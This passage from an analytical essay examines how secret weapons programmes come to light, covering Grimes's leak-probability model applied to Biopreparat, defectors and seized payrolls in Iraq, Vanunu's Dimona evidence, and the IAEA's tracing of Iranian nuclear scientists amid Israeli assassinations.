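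Other defectors followed, but their names have never become public. Some scientists who stayed in Russia published memoirs. After 1991 more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, many for laboratories abroad. Nearly all the testimony comes from Biopreparat. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had yet spoken truthfully about its laboratories, which were the larger and more important part of the programme.

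### Would somebody have talked?

People often dismiss the idea of a big secret project on the ground that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put numbers on that argument. His targets were claims such as a faked Moon landing, but the formula applies to any secret. He assumes that N people know it, that each has the same small probability p of giving it away in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N stays constant, the probability of exposure within t years is:

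L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. When pN is small, that chance is close to pN, and the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−pNt).

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to p. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which gives p = 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to be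 generous to the conspirators.

Nobody has published a firm headcount for Biopreparat alone, so this estimate assumes 30,000 people, a little under half the programme's total. Grimes's formula then gives an 84% chance of exposure over the 16 years from 1973 to 1989 (86% in the simpler version). For a project of 1,000 people lasting five years, both versions give 2%. A government can therefore expect to keep a small, short project secret, even if it could not hide a large, long one.

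The paper contained a mistake, which readers found within days. A commenter on the journal's website pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that some of the curves went down over time. These curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure for a group whose members were dying off, and that chance cannot fall, because an exposed secret does not become secret again. Grimes had used a formula for a constant rate of leaks where the rate was changing. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with one that adds up the rate over the whole period. The results for a constant N did not change, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula with the same p.

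The correction matters for Biopreparat because it did not start with 30,000 people. If its staff had grown steadily from zero to that number over the 16 years, the corrected formula would give a 61% chance of exposure instead of 84%.

The corrected formula also has an odd cap of one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret, so the chance of exposure within the first year cannot exceed 63%. The simpler version has no such cap and is arguably better, though the difference is negligible for a group of 1,000.

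The bigger problem is the estimate of p. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses, since the count for the National Security Agency includes every employee, even janitors. Using the FBI's p instead of the PRISM figure raises the chance of exposing the 1,000-person project within five years from 2% to 66%.

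Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three secrets came out. The rate is therefore probably too high, for the same reason that the known weapons projects are a biased sample. Grimes concedes that this bias is possible but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but nobody can check this without knowing about the secrets that survived. Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough, because people often ignore or disbelieve confessions. For example, Marshal Voroshilov disclosed the weapons to the world's press in a 1938 speech, but Western intelligence agencies still knew very little about the programme.

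Biopreparat, a programme outside the United States, offers a rough check on Grimes's estimates. It employed 30,000 people for 16 years, or 480,000 person-years, before the first known defection. That is about 2 defections per million person-years, roughly half of Grimes's lowest figure. The agreement is weak evidence, because a single defection is statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.05 to 8 per million. Biopreparat is also another secret that came out, so the comparison leaves out programmes that stayed secret.

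The calculation probably should not include all 30,000 staff either, since most did not know what they were working on. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at between 1,000 and 2,000. If only they understood enough to expose the programme, Grimes's p gives a 6% to 12% chance of exposure in 16 years, and the single defection implies a rate of about 30 to 60 in a million. In that case, the cover stories would have protected the programme more effectively than any unusual loyalty among its staff. But counting only the experts probably goes too far, because people who misunderstand their work can still provide a lead, as did the engineer who reported the calcium at Bitterfeld but was wrong about its use.

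An analyst in 1985 could have gone badly wrong with this formula. Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that a Soviet programme of 30,000 people had existed since 1973, and noticed that nobody had come forward in 12 years. The formula gives such a programme only a 25% chance of lasting that long without a leak, so by Bayes' theorem the lack of defectors should have reduced his estimate from 50% to 20%. If he had assumed that only 2,000 people knew the programme's purpose, his estimate would have fallen only to about 48%. The argument that somebody would have talked thus depends mostly on how many people knew the secret, which a well-run secret programme also hides.

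## Defectors and personnel records in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek were right about the main facts of the Soviet biological programme, and Western governments believed them. Iraq's defectors were a more mixed group. In 1991 an engineer revealed a way of enriching uranium that Western intelligence had missed. In 1995 the former head of Iraq's weapons industries said that the country had destroyed its banned weapons, but his statement had little influence in the debate before the 2003 war. By then the United States was arguing for war partly on the word of a defector who had made up his account of a fleet of mobile germ factories.

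### The engineer and the iron discs

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and designated the sites to inspect. The first nuclear team arrived in May and found little sign of a secret programme. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre and apparently wrecked some of them further after the bombing.

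While the team was in the country, an Iraqi fled abroad and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge uranium enrichment project. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992) describes what he revealed. (Jay Davis, an American accelerator expert, is not the British officer who worked on the Pasechnik case.) The project used electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms slightly more, so they land in a different place from the heavier atoms. The Manhattan Project built such machines, called calutrons, but the United States later abandoned them in favor of gaseous diffusion.

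Western analysts had been looking for centrifuges. They had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). But inefficiency matters less to a government that has cheap electricity and would settle for one or two bombs a year.

Kay (1993), in *Eye on Supply*, recalls that American intelligence had already received a poor-quality report from a human source that Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a nuclear site. The report was correct, but photo interpreters didn't believe it because they could see no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply. The power came through an underground cable, and a military exclusion zone made a fence unnecessary. During the war, a pilot with bombs to spare happened to hit the site. Photographs taken two days later showed more than 100 people, five cranes,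 and what looked like giant frisbees coming out of the wreckage.

The engineer's account explained the frisbees, which were calutron magnets. Satellites photographed workers digging up these discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspectors left Iraq. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, where the team had noticed an enormous electrical load. In late June a second team, led by David Kay, went to find the discs. Guards kept the inspectors out of a military base but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw nearly 100 trucks leaving by the back. When colleagues drove round and photographed the trucks, Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors. On 7 July, less than two months after the engineer fled, Iraq declared its enrichment programme.

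American officials had wanted to keep his defection quiet. One told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Saddam Hussein might now put the remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance, which would make them harder for American intelligence to contact.

Analysts might have thought of calutrons earlier if they had paid attention to Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the British-trained physicist who ran the programme. In Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay says that Jaffar's field was close to electromagnetic separation. After leaving the West, Jaffar stopped attending conferences at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Many physicists stop attending conferences after they return home, so his absence was weak evidence of a bomb project, but his speciality was a good reason to include calutrons among the methods to look for. The physicist Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*,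 says he worked out Iraq's choice of method in 1979. By his own account he did not write a report on it until 1995, so it is hard to know how firm his conclusion was at the time.

### The payroll in the car park

By September 1991 Iraq had admitted enriching uranium but still denied trying to build a bomb. Its officials had kept moving the records, and inspectors had found almost no documents at any research or production site. Kay returned with a team of 45 to look for the design, procurement and personnel files of the nuclear project, which had the cover name Petrochemical-3.

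Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's deputy head, described the search in a United Nations oral history. Inspectors had often told their Iraqi minders the evening before an inspection where they wanted to go. This time they asked the minders to come to the hotel at 5.30 in the morning and follow them. On 23 September they found reports on the design of a bomb. The next day they found the staff and procurement files, across the street from hotels that inspection teams had used for months. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and the room. Davis and Kay say only that the target had been known for some time.

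Iraqi forces then held the team in the building's car park for four days. The inspectors had hidden papers and computer disks in their clothes, and they read some of the documents to headquarters over the telephone. Iraq said the papers were mainly personnel records and did not prove there was a weapons programme, according to a CBS broadcast preserved by Past Daily. Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free U.N. observers* (1991) reports an agreement that allowed the team to leave with the documents. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

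The Iraqis underestimated how much personnel records could reveal. Inspectors visiting a building see only what is there that day, and the Iraqis had become good at emptying buildings. A payroll covers people at every site, so it can reveal the size of the whole project and connect places that seem unrelated. Thorne reports that the seized organisation charts and payrolls showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. Job titles also hint at the kind of work. If a government admits only to enriching uranium but the same project employs specialists in shaping explosives, inspectors know what to ask and whom. They can interview colleagues separately and compare their answers. They can also look for a department on the chart that doesn't fit into any building the government has declared.

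Interviews with scientists had already been productive. Late one night that summer, while Iraq still denied having a weapons programme, Jaffar told Kay's team that the country could have built a bomb if it had wanted to. Unprompted, he explained how, in detail that Kay thought nobody could have learned from a book. Kay believes that Jaffar wanted other physicists to know how good he was. After another scientist let something slip, the Iraqis insisted on speaking Arabic and providing the translation themselves.

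A staff list still can't show how close a project is to a working bomb. The inspectors learned more about that from a technical progress report they found on the same mission. Seized papers did not guarantee useful interviews. A later United Nations inspection report describes Iraqi answers as vague, especially when the questions drew on the captured reports.

Davis and Kay give an estimated workforce of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, while The New York Times gives a total of 10,000 or more. Even the lower figure is about ten times the number who reportedly worked on South Africa's bomb. Yet no defector seems to have exposed the calutrons during the 1980s. In the seven months after the war, at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the nuclear programme fled. For a workforce of 27,000, that is about 190 defections per million person-years, almost 50 times the lowest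 leak rate in Grimes's calculation. Defeat evidently changed people's reasons to leave and their opportunities to do so, so a formula that assumes a constant chance of a leak would have been a poor guide to Iraq in 1991.

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 after a four-year absence, they soon asked for a list of names. According to Dawn, the list could have run to thousands of people, and the Americans thought perhaps 100 of them held the important secrets. The inspectors also had the power to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews.

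### What Hussein Kamel said

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had been in charge of developing and making Iraq's banned weapons. He fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Before UNSCOM had questioned him, the Iraqi government claimed that he had been hiding documents and materials without its knowledge, and handed over a large cache found at his farm. A 1999 United Nations report divides UNSCOM's disarmament work into the periods before and after his departure.

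The biggest change concerned biological weapons. In 1994, according to CBW Events, an internal inspection report concluded that Iraq could not make them at its Al Hakam plant because the building lacked proper containment. Some UNSCOM analysts were furious. Iraq's unexplained purchases later convinced the commission that there had been a weapons programme, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted having made germ warfare agents. It still denied putting them into weapons, but dropped that denial after Kamel defected.

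Inspectors met Kamel in Amman on 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the record of that conversation, suggests that he confirmed more about biological weapons than he revealed. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, told him that the commission knew about bombs filled in December 1990. When Ekeus then asked about missile warheads, he suggested the number himself ("25?"), and Kamel said yes. An answer to a leading question is weak confirmation, although Kamel added some details about where the work had taken place.

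He also told the inspectors that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed himself. Iraq had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers, which he described as a first step towards resuming production.

Kamel was in a good position to know, and his statement was more believable because he had just broken with Saddam and wanted to bring down the regime, so he had more to gain by claiming that the weapons still existed. But he was inconsistent about whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons before or after inspections began, and an inspector told him that UNSCOM had found no trace of the destruction. UNSCOM (1998) later explained that Iraq had kept back part of its stocks in 1991 and said it had destroyed them in secret that summer, with no inspectors watching. In February 1996 Kamel went back to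 Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days, so nobody could ask him to clear up the contradictions.

President George W. Bush cited Kamel's defection in October 2002 in making the case against Iraq, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited it at the UN in February 2003. Neither mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons were gone. Democracy Now! recounts how Newsweek obtained the record of the Amman interview and reported the omission only weeks before the invasion.

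By 2003 there was reason to give Kamel's statement less weight, since it was seven years old and Iraq could have made new weapons in the meantime. It was still the best inside testimony about the stocks left over from 1991. Governments were treating gaps in Iraq's paperwork as a sign that the stocks still existed, and Kamel had offered another explanation for the gaps. The Americans later captured a record that gives his account modest support. In the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995), dated seven weeks before the defection, Saddam tells his party that Iraq has no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though he may have been lying to them too.

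### Curveball's trailers

The claim that Iraq had mobile germ factories came mainly from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in late 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build production plants on trailers. He said the trailers parked inside a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, a site near Baghdad, and that an accident there had killed 12 people. The Germans passed his account to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which circulated almost 100 reports under the codename Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he disliked Americans.

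In its 2005 report, the US commission on WMD intelligence described the warnings that followed. An American official who met Curveball briefly in May 2000 thought Curveball had a hangover and had doubts about him. Satellite photographs from 2001 showed a wall at Djerf al-Nadaf where Curveball said the trailers drove in and out. In spring 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of his story. That autumn a German officer warned Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, that Curveball might be making things up. Drumheller said he passed the warning on to the agency's leaders, who denied receiving it.

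The day before Powell's UN speech, the official who had met Curveball read a draft and raised his doubts again. A superior replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness, a chemical engineer, had supervised one of the mobile plants, and he cited three other sources. One of them was a defector whom American military intelligence had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had attached the warning to his report. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, writes in *The Age of Deception* that the speech contained no smoking gun but persuaded many listeners, particularly non-specialists.

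UN inspectors were back in Iraq by then, and carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites before the invasion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. They visited Djerf al-Nadaf that February and found the wall, which the Americans had dismissed as a temporary structure or a deception. The Americans had made the opposite mistake at Tarmiya, where they trusted the photographs and rejected a correct tip. After learning that Iraq could fool a satellite, analysts may have become too ready to assume that it was doing so again. But Tarmiya had an underground cable that someone could find, while the wall across the entrance at Djerf al-Nadaf cast serious doubt on Curveball's story.

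After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, led at first by Kay, searched for the weapons. It learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, about the time he claimed to have started work on the trailers. The group found no evidence of mobile germ factories, and concluded in its 2004 report that two captured trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. In July 2004 the British government's Butler review said that the reports of biological agent production were seriously flawed and that British assessments could no longer be based on them. In 2011 Curveball told The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

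The search also supported Kamel's 1995 statement that staff in the weapons industries had been told to take documents home. Kay's October 2003 testimony, reproduced by American Rhetoric, includes photographs of 97 vials from a scientist's house. Some held strains that could have been used to make biological weapons agents. The vials were evidence that Iraq had kept materials from the old programme, but not that it had a new one.

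### Photographs from Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu, who described Israel's nuclear weapons work to the Sunday Times in 1986, gave outsiders much more to check. He had worked as a technician at Dimona, a nuclear centre in the Negev desert, for about nine years, and had secretly taken almost 60 photographs inside an underground plant that separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The photographs showed control panels, processing equipment and models of weapon parts.

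The newspaper had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier and was wary of another hoax. It asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to question Vanunu at length. Barnaby asked the same things in different ways at different times to see whether the answers changed. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, examined the photographs and thought they left no doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him just before the story appeared on 5 October, and he spent 18 years in prison.

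The Sunday Times estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, and this part of the story is still disputed. Vanunu reported that the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs at 4 kilograms each. A reactor like Dimona's makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running 80% of the time, or 292 days a year, it would need a power of:

40,000 / 292 = about 137 megawatts

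The reactor's original power was usually given as 26 megawatts, which would produce less than 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about two bombs. Either Israel had greatly enlarged the reactor, as the newspaper's experts supposed, or Vanunu's figure was a peak rate that the plant did not sustain all year. Analysts who later compared satellite photographs saw no obvious addition to the cooling towers, which counts against a fivefold increase in power. Many later estimates put Israel's stockpile at around 80 or 90 warheads.

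The estimate could be too high even if Vanunu misled no one. He knew the separation plant, but not the reactor's full operating history or how much of the plutonium Israel had turned into bombs. His photographs could prove what kind of plant it was, but not how intensively it had operated over 20 years.

### Judging a witness

False leads were common in Iraq. Gallucci recalls "an awful lot of bad" human intelligence, much of it from people who walked in and told inspectors to dig up a grave or take a mosque apart. A 1992 United Nations report describes a search for an underground plutonium reactor, which found no such facility. An analyst should therefore start out sceptical of an uncorroborated defector, even one who seems sincere.

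The most useful check is whether the witness had direct access to what he describes. All four of the main witnesses claimed they did, so the claim itself is weak evidence. Employment records are better evidence, and in Curveball's case they would have raised serious doubts. Inspectors who use a payroll to find people to interview can also use it to identify a witness who was never on it, or who left too early to have seen what he describes.

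Documents help only if they are genuine. In April 1995 the inspectors received by fax the first page of a supposed letter to Kamel about the nuclear programme. They had already decided it was a fake when Kamel told them in Amman that its date and opening phrase were wrong. When they linked it to Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, Kamel called him "a professional liar". But Kamel was himself a defector and had his own reasons to belittle a former subordinate. Vanunu's photographs were more convincing than a letter because a forger would have had to invent a working chemical plant that experienced designers found plausible.

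Independence can matter more than the number of sources. Suppose an analyst gives the mobile factories a 20% chance of existing, and thinks each witness's story is four times as likely if the factories exist as if they don't. Four independent witnesses raise the chance to over 98%. If three of them are worthless, the remaining one raises it only to 50%. Powell's four sources sounded like four independent witnesses, but his argument depended very heavily on Curveball.

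Motive is harder to use, because almost every defector has one. Curveball wanted asylum, Kamel wanted power and Vanunu wanted to end Israel's nuclear secrecy. A more useful test is whether a particular statement serves the motive. Curveball's story made him valuable to the people deciding his future, while Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone weakened the case against the ruler he hoped to overthrow.

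Direct questioning could have exposed many of these problems. Barnaby cross-examined Vanunu before the Sunday Times published his story, but the CIA could not question Curveball until a year after the invasion, more than four years after he arrived in Germany.

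## Tracking Iran's nuclear scientists by name

Inspectors in Iraq seized the nuclear project's payroll in a single raid, but in Iran the IAEA had to build its own list of people over about a decade, using purchase orders, travel records, university posts, scientific papers and documents from other governments. The central figure was the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The agency traced a suspected weapons effort through several changes of name by following his jobs. Israel kept its own list and has killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists, which has made the survivors much harder for inspectors to reach.

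### From the Physics Research Centre to SPND

The IAEA (2011) described the chain of organisations in an annex to its November report on Iran. In 1989 Iran founded the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran said the centre worked on defence against nuclear attacks and accidents, but other governments told the agency that the centre managed an undeclared nuclear programme. By the early 2000s the work had moved into the AMAD Plan, which covered a source of uranium, high explosives and a new payload for the Shahab 3 missile. Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer. In late 2003 senior officials ordered the work to stop. The staff stayed to write up their results, and Iran then cleaned or disposed of the equipment.

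Fakhrizadeh later ran a Defence Ministry organisation called SADAT, which had at least seven research centres. In 2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology and merged the centres into it. In February 2011 he moved to a neighbouring site to lead the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials, SPND. The Dispatch (2021) cites an American estimate from 2019 that SPND had 1,500 staff.

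An analyst who searched only for AMAD would have lost the trail in 2003. But a manager can keep his old staff and give them different work. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some uncoordinated work followed. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009. Following Fakhrizadeh's career was therefore a good way for analysts to identify which organisations to watch, but they needed other evidence to tell whether those organisations still had a weapons project.

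Much of the evidence on AMAD came from more than 1,000 pages of documents that a member state had given the agency. Iran called the documents forged but acknowledged some of the people, places and organisations in them. Those admissions are limited evidence of authenticity, since a competent forger would also use real names. The agency gave more weight to the volume and complexity of the documents, and to matching information from more than ten countries, including financial records and details of foreign trips.

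Purchase orders were harder to interpret. In *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, Albright and Brannan studied about 1,600 messages on the centre's purchases in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and think the messages are evidence of a secret military programme. Intercepted orders came from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which, according to Dawn, Albright called essentially a front. Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes a German official who said in 1993 that Germany would block any equipment bound for the university. Global Issues' *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014) argues that analysts saw nuclear-related goods beside the name of a military-linked institution and wrongly assumed that the military was the buyer. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi led the centre and was also on the university's faculty, so an order traced to him would fit either account.

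### Vyacheslav Danilenko

The 2011 annex also described an unnamed "foreign expert". The agency had "strong indications" that his work had helped Iran develop a system for detonating a shell of explosive almost simultaneously over its whole surface, along with high-speed instruments for observing the tests. An implosion bomb needs such a detonation to squeeze its core evenly. A member state said the expert had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme.

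The Washington Post named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, in a passage that the blog Phronesisaical (2011) reproduces. The Post reported that the Physics Research Centre had hired him in the mid-1990s. USIP's *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* gives the same name and adds that he was born in 1934 and had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory. Both identifications came from the IAEA's files, so they are not independent.

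Danilenko's time in Iran is the best-established part of the story. The agency confirmed through three separate routes, including a meeting with him, that he was there from about 1996 to about 2002. Iran later confirmed his stay but dated it to 1996–2001. He lectured there on explosion physics, and the official purpose of his visit was to help Iran make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when certain explosives detonate.

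Danilenko told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, "I am not a nuclear scientist", according to The World (2016). RFE/RL reports that he said he had only taught students to make diamonds for grinding and polishing. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds from the beginning of his career.

Danilenko's own publications make that last claim hard to believe. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, pieced together his career from Russian journals. Danilenko wrote in 2004 that he had worked on making diamonds with explosives from 1960 to 1963, but did not explain what else he did at Chelyabinsk-70. His first open paper, in 1987, covered how the method of detonating an explosive affects the energy it delivers. His second, in 1989, described an electrical technique for timing shock waves. This leaves a gap of more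 than 20 years in the middle of a career at a weapons laboratory. Gorwitz infers that Danilenko probably took part in the laboratory's secret research on shock compression, though that inference depends largely on which group he belonged to.

Member states told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylinder to contain explosive tests at Parchin, a military complex. The cylinder's dimensions matched those of a chamber in Danilenko's publications. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reports that he worked at Parchin with an explosives specialist named Borji, who later ran a company belonging to SPND.

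But diamond makers use closed explosion chambers too, so a matching design would be no surprise if Danilenko had come only to make diamonds. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) also objects that the agency relied on a diamond specialist's paper for the chamber's dimensions. Diamond making and weapons research are closely related. Chelyabinsk-70's scientists were making nanodiamonds in the early 1960s, during their research on shock waves.

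Iran could have said that the chamber in the building made diamonds, but it did not, which weakens that innocent explanation. It said instead that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. When the IAEA took samples there in September 2015, it found no trace of long-term chemical storage, and the chamber was gone. Since the agency's request for access in 2012, satellites had recorded Iran altering the building's walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. Iran may have been hiding conventional weapons work, but its conduct still counts against it.

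Gorwitz reports that Danilenko denied helping Iran build a bomb but admitted to the IAEA that he could not exclude other uses of his information. Danilenko, who came from a nuclear weapons laboratory, taught explosion physics for years to people connected with a suspected weapons programme, but no outsider has shown that he knew what they wanted it for.

### What Iran's scientific papers can show

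The IAEA also searched a decade of Iranian scientific literature. It found groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amirkabir universities publishing on how neutrons are produced and move through materials, and other researchers modelling explosions. The agency acknowledged that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research. Outside analysts read the same journals. *Iranian Nuclear Science Research* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a bibliography that Gorwitz compiled, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), Albright's organisation, surveyed Iranian papers for relevance to weapons.

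Papers can show that a country has a skill, who has it and whom they work with, but they seldom show what the work is for. A country with Iran's civil nuclear programme would publish on neutrons even without a weapons project, so such papers barely raise the probability that it has one.

A university's link to SPND doesn't narrow the search much either. The Institute quotes a Defence Ministry spokesman who said SPND had contracts with 100 universities. The Hoover Institution (2025) counts about 460 universities in Iran, so more than a fifth of them would be under suspicion. SADAT had already used university laboratories and students for research that was openly about conventional weapons, and a student could have worked on such a project without knowing of any nuclear purpose.

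Shared wording is much better evidence of a link between secret and published work than a shared subject is. Member states had given the IAEA secret Iranian studies that modelled a nuclear explosion, and IAEA (2015) noted that some of their wording and measurements resembled those in published Iranian papers. A forger, however, could have copied from the published papers. Iran replied that those papers came from one person's doctoral research, and showed the agency the thesis. The agency concluded from all its evidence that Iran had modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

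### Two trips to Russia

Reporters have since used the same methods. In a Financial Times investigation, *The covert trip by Iranian nuclear experts to Russia*, Johnson and Seddon (2025) identified five Iranians who flew to Moscow on 4 August 2024 and claimed to work for DamavandTec, a small Tehran consultancy. Two of them had service passports with consecutive numbers, issued on the same day in June.

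Company filings connected one traveller, Javad Ghasemi, with a firm that the United States had sanctioned as a buyer for SPND. Another, Soroush Mohtashami, was an expert on neutron generators, which have medical and industrial uses but can also help trigger a bomb. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a close associate of Fakhrizadeh, co-supervised Mohtashami's 2023 doctorate. A third man, who Western officials said was a counter-intelligence officer, had no academic profile and appeared in no company records.

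Their host, Oleg Maslennikov, had co-written at least six papers on klystrons, vacuum tubes that amplify radio signals. Klystrons power particle accelerators and can power the X-ray machines that photograph a test implosion. Albright's best guess was that the visitors wanted such X-ray equipment, but the documents do not specify what they wanted. The reporters wrote that the trip alone would not change Western assessments of Iran's programme.

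DamavandTec had also sent a Russian supplier a letter asking for three radioactive isotopes, including tritium, which can boost a warhead's explosive power. The letter gave no quantity, tritium has civilian uses and the reporters found no sign of a delivery, so a former NATO official's description of the request as a "smoking gun" seems too strong. But the false affiliations make an ordinary academic exchange unlikely.

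*Iranian Nuclear Experts Held Second Covert Meeting With Russian Weapons Institute* (Johnson and Seddon, 2025) describes a second trip that November, when four university researchers, again posing as DamavandTec employees, visited a laser company in St Petersburg. The United States had sanctioned DamavandTec the month before the second article appeared, according to Israel Hayom (2025).

### Killing the people on the list

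In 2007 the United Nations put Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani on a public sanctions list. Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010, but Israel killed him in June 2025. A remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020 in a roadside ambush that most observers attribute to Israel. Israel surely had its own intelligence on both men, so the sanctions list may not have contributed to either death. Still, an assassin can use the same names, posts and addresses that an inspector needs to arrange an interview.

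FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, writes that Israel killed five other nuclear scientists between 2007 and 2012. In June 2025, Israel killed many more in twelve days, along with many of their relatives. Arab News reports at least 14 scientists killed (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). Israel named eleven, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) puts the total at almost 20, based on press reports. The Institute adds that one of the dead in those press reports was a scientist's wife, and another was an AI expert who may just have been in the building next door.

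Iran also hanged one of its own nuclear scientists, Roozbeh Vadi, whom it accused of helping Israel find his colleagues. Ynet's *'Dead men walking'*, summarising a Telegraph report, adds that Iran had moved surviving scientists into hiding and that Israel had a list of roughly 100 names.

The killings resumed with the war of 2026. Salem and Shalev report in CNN's *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined* that the first strikes in late February killed SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian. About a month later, a strike killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included laboratory workers and "the ranks that could replace them".

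One of the dead was Mohammad Reza Kia. CNN could find only a few research papers by him, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir from 2010 to 2017. Israel may have known more, but the public evidence would also fit many Iranian engineers who never worked on a weapon. If evidence this thin is misleading, an inspector who acts on it loses only a few hours, whereas an attack may kill someone who had no part in a weapons program.

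### What inspectors can still learn

In 2010 the Security Council required Iran to give the IAEA access to people as well as sites and documents. But a government whose scientists are being murdered has an obvious reason to refuse interviews, even if it has nothing to hide. Suppose a state with a secret project refuses interviews 90% of the time and an innocent one refuses 20% of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of a secret project. If killings raise the innocent state's refusal rate to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and a refusal is almost no evidence of a secret project.

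Assassinations do not explain all of Iran's reluctance. Iran had stopped substantive discussion of the weapons allegations by August 2008, before most of the early assassinations. It held a series of expert meetings with the agency in 2015, after those assassinations had stopped, but it was also negotiating for sanctions relief at the time.

Inspectors' access was much worse in 2026. In June Iran barred them from the main sites bombed the year before, according to AFP's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). In August Iran's atomic energy chief demanded an agreed procedure for wartime inspections, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By November the IAEA could not verify an underground enrichment plant or account for 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, according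 to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

Personnel signals have lost much of their value too. Every Iranian nuclear scientist now has good reason to stop publishing, move house and avoid conferences, whatever they work on. Strikes have also hit university departments. When a scientist stops publishing, that might once have suggested recruitment into a secret project, but it could now mean that the scientist is frightened, unemployed or dead.

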